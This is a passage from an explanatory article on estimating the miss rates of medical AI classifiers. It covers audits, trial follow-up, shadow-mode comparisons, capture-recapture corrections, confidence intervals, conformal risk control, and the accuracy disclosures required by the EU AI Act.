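A random audit satisfies the assumption by design, because chance alone decides which cleared patients get the test. It is expensive, however, because many patients must be tested to find each miss. The example hospital has only one miss in every 892 negatives. About a third of audits of 892 negatives would find no misses and so give an estimated sensitivity of 100%, so an audit's result needs a confidence interval.

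Auditors can find more misses with the same number of tests by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. In the Norwegian sample, 252 cancers scored below 10, and 117 of them (46%) scored 8 or 9, although those scores made up only a fifth of the examinations below 10. An auditor might therefore test half of the scans just below the threshold and one in twenty of the rest. Each miss from the first group then counts as two and each from the second as twenty, which keeps the estimated total unbiased. Skipping the lowest scores would make the estimate too low, since 26 of the Norwegian cancers scored 1.

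For many conditions, though, a hospital cannot give healthy people the definitive test. It will not take tissue from the breasts of women with normal mammograms, or thread a catheter into the arteries of hundreds of people to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened artery walls that can burst. Auditors usually settle for rereading the same image more carefully, which cannot reveal cases the image does not show. CT angiography, for example, uses X-rays and an injected dye to image blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence-based biomarkers for the diagnosis and treatment of neurological conditions*, a review, reports that some researchers put the share of aneurysms it misses as high as 21.6%, with small ones the most likely to be missed. An audit that only reread those scans would count many of these patients as true negatives.

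### Waiting for the misses to surface

Screening programmes instead wait to see which women are later diagnosed with cancer. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, another analysis of Danish data, counts a woman as positive if tissue analysis proved breast cancer and as negative if she stayed free of cancer for 24 months. This method covers every woman, flagged or not, and nobody needs an extra test. It adds many cancers to the count. In the Danish comparison with first readers, 27.4% of all cancers were interval cancers, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures in which screening detects only about 70% of cancers, even with two radiologists reading each mammogram.

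Follow-up wrongly counts tumours that were not yet visible at screening as misses, and visible tumours that grow too slowly to be found within two years as true negatives.

The best evidence of this kind on AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published in *The Lancet*. It included 105,915 women. In one group, software sorted the mammograms so that one radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with high scores, and it also marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes, from which the numbers of cancers follow:

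| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers (calculated) | 82 | 93 |
| Cancers detected at screening (calculated) | 338 | 262 |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, here 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin, so AI-supported screening met the standard for non-inferiority. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, since a difference at least as large as the one observed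 would often arise by chance if AI had no effect (p = 0.41).

Hall (2026) went further in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, writing of "significant decreases" in interval cancers. One radiologist he interviewed cited 12% fewer interval cancers and 16% fewer invasive ones. Those percentages match the counts, but Gommers and colleagues present the invasive cancers (75 versus 89) only descriptively. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 or more about one time in four.

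The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but the gain came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, not from a fall in interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found about 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer surfaced afterwards. If the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by several times as many. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of detectable tumours, yet the total found at screening or afterwards was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other.

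Chance may explain part of that gap. The rest would be tumours in the women screened without AI that nobody had found by the end of the follow-up, so the trial counted them as absent. Adding 65 such tumours would lower the sensitivity of double reading from 73.8% to about 62%. Some of them may grow too slowly ever to cause harm, so it is debatable whether all of them should count as misses. Gommers and colleagues could not settle this with one screening round, which two of the radiologists Hall interviewed named as a limitation.

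A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the interval cancers are those that radiologists and software together failed to catch. The trial does not show what the software would miss by itself. The interval cancer results appeared in early 2026, more than three years after recruitment ended in December 2022. The first analysis, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, covered 80,033 women and could compare only the cancers found at screening, 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. A deployer who waits for this kind of follow-up may learn the miss rate of a version that the developer has already replaced.

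### Running the classifier unseen beside normal care

A hospital can find missed cases sooner by running the software in shadow mode, where it runs in the background while staff work as usual without seeing its output. Specialists later review the cases where the software's output differs from the staff's conclusions.

Researchers at Northwell Health, a large US healthcare network, compared radiologists' findings with those of software from the Israeli company Aidoc that looks for brain aneurysms on CT angiography. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that the software processed 3,856 scans from routine care and agreed with the radiologists on more than 96% of them. Specialist neuroradiologists examined the disagreements, according to Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*. They confirmed 55 aneurysms that only the software had found and 30 that only the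 radiologists had found, and they rejected 46 of the software's other findings as false alarms. *Real-World Study* gives a sensitivity of 84.6% for the software and 71.8% for the radiologists.

These figures are consistent only with the software and the radiologists both finding the same 110 aneurysms. The software then found 165 of 195 (84.6%) and the radiologists found 140 of 195 (71.8%). These counts also match the other percentages in the press reports, including that 78.2% of the software's findings were correct and that the 55 aneurysms only the software found would have raised the radiologists' total by 39%.

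| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 110 | 55 |
| Software missed it | 30 | Unknown |

The number of aneurysms that both the software and the radiologist missed is unknown, but the published sensitivities are calculated as if it were zero. Both gave a negative result on about 3,600 scans, and the specialists reviewed only disagreements, so any aneurysm on those scans was counted as absent. This is verification bias again, but in a milder form, because a case goes uncounted only if both readers miss it.

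The comparison between software and radiologists is still valid despite this problem. Both sensitivities have the same denominator, so extra aneurysms would lower them in the same proportion and leave the 39% unchanged. A hospital can therefore rely on these figures to judge whether the software adds anything, and it can break them down by department. Russo reports that the software found 18 additional aneurysms among Northwell's inpatients, with seven false alarms, but among outpatients it found only four and raised more false alarms than that. To learn how many aneurysms the software misses, a hospital still has to fill in the fourth cell.

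#### Estimating what both missed

Ecologists face the same problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it carries a mark. This capture-recapture method works here too, with the radiologists making the first catch and the software the second. The radiologists found 140 aneurysms, and the software found 110 of those, or 78.6%. If it finds the same share of the aneurysms that radiologists miss, its 55 extra finds are 78.6% of 70, and the other 15 escaped both. In general,

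total = (found by the software × found by radiologists) ÷ found by both = 165 × 140 ÷ 110 = 210.

When sensitivity is calculated out of 210 aneurysms, the software's falls from 84.6% to about 79% and the radiologists' falls from 71.8% to about 67%. The software's false-negative rate rises from 15% to 21%.

AuntMinnie's *AANS* reports similar results from a conference study of a competing product, Rapid Aneurysm, on 11,694 CT angiography scans. Reviewers confirmed aneurysms on 524 of the 1,206 scans that the software, the radiologists or both had flagged. The software had found 460 of these and the radiologists 372, which means that both had found 308. Adding the formula's estimate of about 32 that both missed lowers the software's sensitivity from 87.8% to 83%.

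Even these lower figures are probably too high. The formula assumes that the software's misses are independent of the radiologists', so that the software is as likely to find an aneurysm a radiologist overlooked as any other. But small aneurysms are harder for both to find. The senior author of the Northwell study said that many of the extra aneurysms the software found were among the smallest, and *Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System* notes that even experts struggle to label aneurysms under 3 millimetres consistently.

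An invented example shows how far off the estimate could be. Suppose the Northwell scans contained 100 easy aneurysms, of which the software finds 95% and radiologists find 90%, and 143 hard ones, of which they find 49% and 35%. Within each group, the software's misses are independent of the radiologists'. Rounded to whole numbers, this produces the counts that Northwell observed: 110 found by both, 55 by the software alone and 30 by radiologists alone. In this example, the software and radiologists both missed 48 of the 243 aneurysms, and the software's sensitivity is 68%. A hospital with 210 aneurysms could produce the same three counts, so readers cannot tell from the counts alone which total is correct.

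The Mirai data, in which the radiologists' misses overlapped with the software's, can be used to check the formula. At the 0.20 threshold, the formula predicts that 16 cancers were missed by both, but the actual number was 82.

| | Northwell | Rapid Aneurysm | Mirai at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 110 | 308 | 575 |
| Found by software only | 55 | 152 | 66 |
| Found by radiologists only | 30 | 64 | 141 |
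| Missed by both, estimated | 15 | 32 | 16 |
| Missed by both, from follow-up | – | – | 82 |
| Software's sensitivity, ignoring joint misses | 84.6% | 87.8% | 82.0% |
| Software's sensitivity, capture-recapture | 78.6% | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Software's sensitivity, from follow-up | – | – | 74.2% |

The correction removed less than a quarter of the error in Mirai's estimated sensitivity. Corrections in the aneurysm studies may remove more or less. A deployer should treat 79% as an upper limit on the Northwell software's sensitivity unless there is reason to think that the software and the radiologists are good at finding different kinds of aneurysm.

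Small counts can also make the estimate too high. In *Worthwhile or Not?*, neuroradiologists made a separate reference reading of brain MRI scans and scored each suspicious finding from 0 to 3. Among findings scored 2 or 3, three appeared in both the software's output and the original report, 29 only in the software's output, and one only in the report. The formula predicts that both missed about ten findings, but the neuroradiologists found two such findings. One more or one fewer finding that appeared only in the report would have changed the prediction by about ten.

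The remedy is a third reading of scans that both the software and the radiologist called negative. At Northwell, if the estimate of 15 is right, specialists would have to read about 240 of these scans for each aneurysm they found. That workload probably explains why companies and hospitals rarely do it. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, a press release, describes an internal study of 237,905 examinations. Its review was better than Northwell's in two ways. Reviewers did not know whether a finding came from the software or the radiologist, and they also checked a sample of the findings on which the two agreed. But they too reviewed only cases in which at least one of the two had found something. The release's headline figure, an average of about 40% more findings, is the same kind of figure as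 Northwell's 39% and gives no information about the software's miss rate.

### Reference labels that share the classifier's errors

All these methods compare the classifier's output with a reference label for each case, so a wrong label can hide a miss. The risk is greatest when the labels and the classifier tend to be wrong about the same cases.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, checked the labels of 50 knee X-rays from a public repository. They had trained an osteoarthritis classifier on other X-rays and labels from the same repository, so it could have learned any mistakes in those labels. One radiologist and two trainees then graded the 50 images without seeing the labels or the classifier's output. Of the 25 images labelled healthy, they judged five to show osteoarthritis and 14 to be indeterminate. They judged none of the 25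 labelled diseased to be healthy.

The choice of labels changed the experiment's conclusion. Fifty-one secondary-school students had classified the images with and without the classifier's help. When their answers were scored against the repository labels, the help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. When they were scored against the panel on the 27 images it found clear, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. If the classifier misses disease that the repository labels also miss, scoring against those labels marks a student who accepts its answer as correct and a student who spots the disease as wrong.

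The panel could be wrong, however. Before discussing the images, its members agreed poorly on whether disease was present (kappa 0.38), and their grades were more severe overall than the repository's. Baltay and colleagues accept that the panel may simply have been stricter.

Large evaluations often take their labels from radiologists' reports, so the labels include the radiologists' misses. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* used a program to extract labels from chest X-ray reports. The researchers knew that reports omit fractures, so they used CT scans of the same patients to check 11 cases where the fracture-detection software had flagged a fracture that the report did not mention. Such a check can show that an apparent false positive was a correct detection, but it can't reveal a fracture that both the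 software and the report missed, which is still counted as a true negative.

The problem gets worse once the hospital switches the software on, because radiologists then write their reports with its output in front of them. In the running example, the classifier flags 90 of 100 positive patients, so its true false-negative rate is 10%. Suppose a radiologist working alone would find 80 of the 90 flagged patients and seven of the ten misses. Measured against those reports, the classifier finds 80 of 87 positives, and its false-negative rate appears to be 8%. If the radiologist instead sees the flags, confirms all 90, and looks less closely at the other patients, finding only four of the ten misses, the reports contain 94 positives and the rate appears to be 4%. If the radiologist trusted the classifier completely, the rate would appear to be zero.

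Hospitals that monitor their software automatically may still overlook some of the cases it missed. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT-4 Turbo could monitor Aidoc's software for detecting brain haemorrhage, using 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. The software had flagged 13,569 scans, so any missed haemorrhages would be among the other 319,000 or so. A language model can read that many radiology reports at little expense, but it can find only the haemorrhages that a radiologist mentioned, and a radiologist who has seen no flag may be less likely to mention one.

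The Northwell radiologists never saw the software's output, so their reports were independent of it. A hospital already using the software can get the same independence by hiding the output for a small random share of scans until the radiologist has filed a first report. Radiologists would then have to read those scans twice, and patients in the sample with urgent findings would lose the faster reading the software was meant to provide.

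## How certain can a stated miss rate be?

Even a hospital that has found every miss has only an estimate of the miss rate, because another year's patients would give a different count. The classifier in the running example missed ten of 100 positives. On the next 10,000 scans from the same clinic, the same classifier might miss six or 14. A stated miss rate therefore needs a range, and its width depends on how many positives the evaluators had.

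### Why the number of positives matters

The uncertainty in a miss rate is usually reported as a 95% confidence interval. Clopper and Pearson published the exact version in 1934. If a classifier misses 10 of 100 positives, the interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. The lower limit is the true miss rate at which ten or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which ten or fewer would. A developer who reports a 10% miss rate from this test therefore cannot rule out a true rate of one in six.

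This calculation doesn't use the 9,900 scans without the condition. They matter only because a hospital has to collect them to find those with it.

| Misses | Positives | Stated miss rate | 95% interval | Scans needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.3–44.5% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 4.9–17.6% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 8.2–12.0% | 100,000 |

Very large datasets can contain few positives. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (Altman, 2026) pooled 66,951 heart recordings to build software that detects a rare electrical abnormality, and only 142 showed it. The final test used 6,713 recordings, 14 of them positive. One miss among those 14 would be a miss rate of 7%, with an interval from 0.2% to 34%. The 6,699 negatives would be enough to estimate the specificity to within about one percentage point.

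The interval also assumes that the positives are independent. For ChatGPT Health's 33 misses in 64 responses, the formula gives 39% to 64%, but those responses came from only four written cases, so the interval for the miss rate on emergencies in general should be wider.

### When a test finds no misses

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n positives is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So after no misses in n positives, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, provided n is above 30 or so. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no misses in 100 positives, the upper limit is about 3%. To claim a rate below 1%, a developer needs about 300 positives without a miss, and a claim of below 0.1% requires about 3,000.

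The rule is familiar from drug safety, where trials often end with no cases of a feared side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also applies to subgroups, each with its own, smaller n. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, since most unobserved side effects will be rarer than 3 ÷ n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of any report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions apply to a developer's claim of no misses.

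### How much an audit can establish

The hospital in the running example cleared 8,920 scans, ten of them wrongly, so its false omission rate is 0.11%. Suppose it rereads a random 1,000 of those scans and catches any miss among them. The chance of finding no misses is (1 − 0.0011)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in three.

The hospital reread 1,000 of the 8,920 scans the classifier cleared and found no misses. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the false omission rate is 0.3%, or about 27 misses across all the cleared scans. The classifier correctly flagged 90 positives, so the audit cannot rule out that it misses 27 of 117 patients with the condition, a false-negative rate of 23%.

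Finding one miss in 1,000 scans would improve the estimate. It would scale up to about nine misses among all the cleared scans, which gives a false-negative rate of 9%, close to the truth. But the upper limit on the false omission rate would rise to 0.47%, which allows 42 misses and a false-negative rate of 32%.

A larger audit helps only up to a point. To show that the false-negative rate is no higher than 10%, the hospital would need to audit about 2,700 scans and find no misses. With ten misses among the 8,920, that would happen only about one time in 20. If the hospital reread all 8,920, it would find all ten, and its range for future patients would again be 4.9% to 17.6%. Beyond that, the only way to narrow the range is to find more positives, by auditing for several years or by pooling results with similar hospitals.

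### Conformal risk control

The hospital has so far measured the miss rate at a threshold that someone else chose. It can also work in the other direction, by naming the highest miss rate it will accept and letting the data pick the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a way to do this that comes with a guarantee. For a classifier that flags or clears each case, it works as follows:

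1. The developer sets aside n positive cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Each calibration case gets a loss of 1 if the classifier misses it at a given threshold and 0 if the classifier flags it. Raising the threshold can only add misses.
3. At each threshold, the developer counts the misses, k, and works out (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1).
4. The developer picks the highest threshold at which this figure does not exceed the target.

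With 100 calibration positives and a target of 10%, the developer may use a threshold at which the classifier misses nine of the positives, because 10 ÷ 101 is 9.9%. Ten misses would be too many, because 11 ÷ 101 is 10.9%.

The extra 1 stands for the next patient. If that patient is positive and resembles the 100 calibration positives, their score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when all the scores are ranked. With the threshold set at the tenth-lowest calibration score, the classifier misses the new patient only if their score ranks among the lowest ten, a chance of 10 in 101. The more obvious method, picking the threshold at which the observed miss rate just meets the target, does not give this protection, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, because the observed rate varies from one sample to the next.

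The loss can also be a value between 0 and 1. When a scan shows several abnormalities, the loss can be the fraction that the software missed. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows how to do this.

The argument applies to any classifier, however it works and however good it is. A poor classifier ends up with a low threshold and flags nearly everyone. But the argument does require the new cases and the calibration cases to come from the same source, so that no one could tell from a case's position in the queue whether it was the new one. Statisticians call this exchangeability. It may no longer hold after a hospital buys a new scanner.

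### On average, or with a stated probability

The 10% in this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but each developer draws only one. With 100 positives and nine permitted misses, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold would exceed 10% for about 45% of developers, and it would be about 14% or more for one in ten.

Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *RetinaGuard*, measured this spread in software that reads photographs of the retina and refers doubtful ones to an eye doctor. They called an automated decision unsafe if the software got the overall result wrong or missed a disease. They set a 5% target for the share of all photographs on which the system accepted an unsafe decision. When they redrew the calibration and test sets at random many times, the rate averaged 4.9% but was 6.9% or higher in a tenth of the draws.

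The unsafe rate also depends on the denominator. In the main test, the system accepted 37.7% of the photographs, and 5.5% of all photographs were accepted with an unsafe decision, so about 15% of the accepted decisions were unsafe.

A deployer may want to know that its own threshold is safe, not only that such thresholds are safe on average. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) distinguishes the average guarantee from a stricter one, in which the developer also specifies the probability, such as 95%, that the miss rate at the chosen threshold stays below the target. *Learn then Test* (2021) gives a general method for obtaining the stricter guarantee. The method assumes that each candidate threshold is unsafe, and passes it only if seeing as few misses as were observed would be improbable (below 5%, say) if the true miss rate were above the target.

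A developer who tries many thresholds this way will sooner or later find one that passes by luck. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted 5% by the number of candidates. The number of misses a developer can tolerate then shrinks quickly:

| Rule for a 10% target, with 100 calibration positives | Misses allowed |
|---|---|
| Observed rate meets the target (no guarantee) | 10 |
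| Conformal risk control (guarantee on average) | 9 |
| 95% confidence, one threshold fixed in advance | 4 |
| 95% confidence, ten candidate thresholds | 2 |
| 95% confidence, 885 candidate thresholds | 0 |

Misses only increase as the threshold rises, so a developer checking the false-negative rate can start at the lowest threshold, work upwards and stop at the first failure, without correcting for testing several thresholds. This shortcut may not work for other figures.

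### Silencing alarms in intensive care

In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) applied the stricter guarantee to bedside monitors. They used data from three US hospitals on 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Experts had judged 71% of the alarms false. The software keeps each alarm, silences it or defers it to a person.

They chose to limit the false omission rate, the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, to at most 5% with 95% confidence. They tested three versions of the software, trained from different random starting points, on 482 alarms, 137 of them genuine. The three versions silenced 265, 259 and 256 alarms, of which two, three and one were genuine. On average, the software silenced 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones.

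A nurse would want to know the second percentage, the share of genuine alarms that are silenced, but the guarantee does not cover it directly. If 5% of the 260 silenced alarms were genuine, 13 of the 137 genuine alarms, or 9.5%, would be silenced. The observed 1.5% is much lower, but all three runs used the same 137 genuine alarms, and for the version that silenced three of them the 95% interval is 0.5% to 6.3%.

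The gap between the two figures widens as the limit rises. In a second experiment, Syed and Yasaei divided all the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. They did this three times. With a 5% limit, the software silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms (2.4%). Doubling the limit to 10% raised that number more than sixfold, to 690 (16%), because the software silenced many more alarms altogether.

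#### The price of trying many policies

Syed and Yasaei first declared 885 candidate policies, combining 59 thresholds on the classifier's score with 15 on a second score for signal quality. A single policy fixed in advance can pass the 5% limit by silencing 59 alarms in the calibration data if none of them is genuine, but a policy that is one of 885 candidates has to silence 191, again with none genuine.

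In the stricter version of the experiment, the researchers chose each policy on one set of alarms and tested it on another. With all 885 candidates, only one of 15 runs produced a policy that passed. With 30 candidates, all of them thresholds on the classifier's score, seven runs did. With three candidates, only one did, since so short a list may not contain a good threshold. A rule that used the first set of alarms to choose the length of the list did best, producing a passing policy in eight of 15 runs. The researchers devised this rule after seeing the 885 candidates do badly, and they describe the finding as exploratory, although the same pattern appeared on the standard test set.

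Skipping the correction is tempting because it lets the software silence more alarms. Syed and Yasaei compared three ways of choosing among the same 59 thresholds, this time using all the calibration data both to choose and to test:

| How the threshold was chosen (5% limit) | False alarms silenced | Runs over the limit on new alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Highest threshold whose observed rate meets the limit | 82.8% | 10 of 15 |
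| Exact upper limit, no correction for 59 candidates | 71.7% | 3 of 14 |
| Exact upper limit with correction | 57.3% | 0 of 14 |

The researchers had 1,555 calibration alarms. They project that they would need about 4,000 before every run could pass at 5% with 885 candidates, and about 2,000 with 59 candidates.

Testing thresholds from the lowest upwards did not help here. In 15 of 18 runs, the software silenced no alarms at the lowest threshold, so the procedure had nothing to test and stopped at once. The share of genuine alarms among those silenced can also rise or fall as the threshold goes up, which ordinary conformal risk control does not allow. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the average guarantee to such figures, provided the calibration set is large relative to the number of thresholds tried.

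#### Patients for whom the limit failed

The 5% limit applies to all silenced alarms together. Among silenced alarms from recordings with no usable pulse signal, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where every signal was present. The smaller group's rate exceeded the limit in two of three repetitions, while the overall rate stayed within it. There were too few alarms in that group to support a separate guarantee for it. Syed and Yasaei note that refusing to silence alarms without a pulse signal would have little downside.

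Their proof also assumes that the alarms are independent, but the 5,037 alarms come from 2,260 recordings, and the data do not identify patients. As a check, they resampled whole recordings instead of single alarms, and no decision changed. They do not present this check as a second guarantee.

### A 90% guarantee that covers 56% of the deaths

A guarantee can also hold as stated but protect the wrong people. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied software that predicts which lung-cancer patients will die within two years. For each patient, the software lists the outcomes it cannot rule out. If the list contains only survival, the software releases the patient without human review. If the list contains only death, the software flags the patient. A person decides in every other case.

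The standard guarantee for such lists is coverage: for at least 90% of patients, the list includes what actually happens. Of the 123 patients in the study, 28 (22.8%) died within two years. Scale that up to 1,000 patients, of whom 228 die. Coverage of 90% permits 100 wrong lists, and nothing in the guarantee prevents all 100 from belonging to patients who die. The lists would then be right for only 128 of the 228, or 56%. In general,

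coverage of true events ≥ 1 − α ÷ π,

where α is the permitted share of errors and π is the prevalence. When the prevalence is no higher than α, the floor is zero.

Li and colleagues then showed how a sensible-looking adjustment can concentrate the errors among the patients who die. The software had learned from a group of patients with a higher death rate, so its scores were too high for the new group. A common adjustment shifts all the scores down until their average matches the local death rate. Before the adjustment, the software released nobody. Afterwards, only 42.5% of patients needed human review, and coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the software now released 39% of the patients who died within two years.

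Those figures are averages over 200 random divisions of the same 123 patients. Each division left 61 patients for testing, about 14 of whom died, and the results varied widely. With a second model, based on features of the patients' scans, the software released about 41% of the patients who died, both with and without the repair. The common fault is that one threshold applied to every patient, so its position depended mostly on the survivors, who were the large majority.

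#### Why a 1% target needs 99 positives

The remedy is to set the threshold for releasing patients using only those who died, as in the four steps above. That takes enough deaths. Even with no misses in the calibration set, (0 + 1) ÷ (n + 1) must not exceed the target, so n has to be at least 1 ÷ α − 1:

| Target miss rate | Fewest calibration positives | Cases needed on average at 1% prevalence |
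|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 900 |
| 5% | 19 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99,900 |

With 98 positives, the lowest miss rate that can be stated is 1 ÷ 99, or 1.01%. No threshold meets a 1% target, so the software has to send everyone to a person. Li and colleagues calibrated on 31 patients at a time with a 10% target, which requires at least nine deaths. On average seven of the 31 had died, and 77% of divisions had fewer than nine deaths. Releases of patients who died fell from 39% to 1.7%, but only because 95.6% of all patients now went to human review.

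For a condition as rare as the one Altman studied, collecting 99 positives would take about 47,000 recordings. That number is the minimum, and it allows no misses among the calibration cases, so one positive with an unusually low score can lower the threshold for everyone. With more positives, some misses are allowed. The Mirai data contain 864 cancers, so a 1% target would allow seven misses. Mirai misses 49 at a threshold of 0.05 and three at 0.02, where it clears only about 10% of mammograms, so a threshold that met the target would lie between the two.

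The lung-cancer study is small and retrospective, and the researchers had to exclude patients whose two-year outcome they did not know. They present it as a demonstration of how the failure happens. The 39% figure is specific to this model and these patients, but the floor on coverage and the minimum number of positives follow from arithmetic and hold for any classifier.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

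Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for hazardous sequences, but a new order may belong to a kind of hazard that their software has no examples of. Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, tested this case by leaving out one biological family of toxins at a time, calibrating on the others with a 5% target, and then screening the family left out. The 5% guarantee no longer applied, because the new hazards did not come from the same source as the calibration cases. A weaker guarantee adds to the 5% a measure of how far the new scores differ from the calibration scores, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). That measure ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 across families, which raised the ceiling on the miss rate to between 24% and 49%.

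The software missed none of the test hazards, but each family had only five to 29 of them. A family with no misses in 29 hazards could still have a miss rate of about 10%, and one with no misses in five could have a rate of 45%. Hasan cautions that the added term is a coarse approximation and that the proper figure could be higher, so 49% is not a firm limit. Calculating that figure requires examples of the new hazards, which a company will not have when the first one arrives.

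In one version of the test, the software relied only on similarity to known hazardous sequences. It met the target miss rate for an unfamiliar family only by flagging every harmless order as well, which made the screening useless.

In medicine, the change is often in equipment or patients. Sulman and colleagues tested their retinal software, with its 5% target, on photographs from another population and other cameras. The system referred 87.4% of the photographs to a doctor, but unsafe accepted decisions still made up 6.8% of all the photographs, or more than half of the decisions it accepted. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, which the researchers derived from diagnostic keywords.

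They also deliberately degraded the original photographs. In the worst case, the unsafe rate rose from about 5% to 53.1%. A separate check that refers poor images before diagnosis brought the worst case down to 28.0%, still far above the target. For severely blurred images, the system estimated the average risk of a wrong decision at 13%, lower than its 36% estimate for clear images, but the actual error rate was 72%.

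Such differences between hospitals can be easy for software to detect even when they have nothing to do with disease. Altman trained a program to tell the two sources of heart recordings apart, using only recordings without the abnormality. Given one recording from each source, it correctly identified which was which about 95% of the time, and about 90% of the time after noise filtering. A threshold calibrated on one source may therefore not suit the other.

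### How often to estimate the rate again

None of these studies tested a schedule for re-estimating a miss rate, but they do suggest re-estimating it when there is a new scanner or camera, software version, site, or group of patients. If only the prevalence has changed, a deployer can recalculate the false omission rate from the new prevalence and the old sensitivity and specificity. Assuming that nothing else has changed is risky, though, because the radar classifier's miss rate rose from 17% in testing to 33% in live use.

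To detect gradual changes, a deployer should schedule checks by the number of positives collected rather than by the calendar. Suppose the classifier's false-negative rate doubles from 10% to 20%, and the hospital investigates whenever it sees 16 or more misses among 100 positives. It would notice the change 87% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If it instead checks after every 25 positives and investigates at six or more misses, it would notice the change in only 38% of checks. A hospital with 10,000 scans a year and a prevalence of 1% collects 100 positives in a year, so a quarterly figure would mostly reflect chance. At the same prevalence, a hospital with 50,000 scans a year would collect 100 in about ten weeks. Both calculations assume that the hospital finds every miss. A hospital that audits only a sample would need longer.

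Between estimates of the miss rate, a deployer can monitor measures that don't require a diagnosis, such as the share of cases flagged, the spread of scores and image quality. The retinal software's average predicted risk rose from 36% to 49% in the new population, which would have been a warning. But another of its measures of uncertainty hardly changed, and the predicted risk fell on badly blurred images, so steady readings do not show that the miss rate is steady.

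A hospital that has just replaced its scanners can't wait for later diagnoses to reveal the misses, so it has to audit cleared scans from the new machines. If it rereads 1,000 of them and finds no misses, the upper limit on the false omission rate will again be 0.3%.

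## What must developers disclose, and what do they disclose?

Before buying the software, a hospital depends on what the developer discloses, because it can audit the scans the software clears only once the software is running. Laws in the European Union and the United States require developers to disclose some information about accuracy, but they don't explicitly mention the miss rate.

### "Accuracy" in the EU AI Act

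The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". AI in a medical device is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale.

Developers of these systems must give deployers instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, as amended in July 2026, requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy, "including its metrics", that the developer has tested and that deployers can expect. The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, presumably including a new scanner or blurred images. They must give performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".

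The European Commission's *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics. It does not specify how to measure accuracy, but calls on the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks. Neither article mentions sensitivity, a confidence interval or a threshold.

A developer could state a level of accuracy and a metric without telling the deployer anything about misses. Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a classifier gets right. For the classifier in the running example, that is 9,000 of 10,000 scans, or 90%. A program that cleared every scan would score 99%, because 9,900 of the scans don't show the condition, but it would miss all 100 that do. Article 13 also requires the information to be complete, clear and relevant to deployers, so a regulator would have grounds to object if a developer declared only overall accuracy. No regulator has done so,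 because the duty doesn't apply yet.

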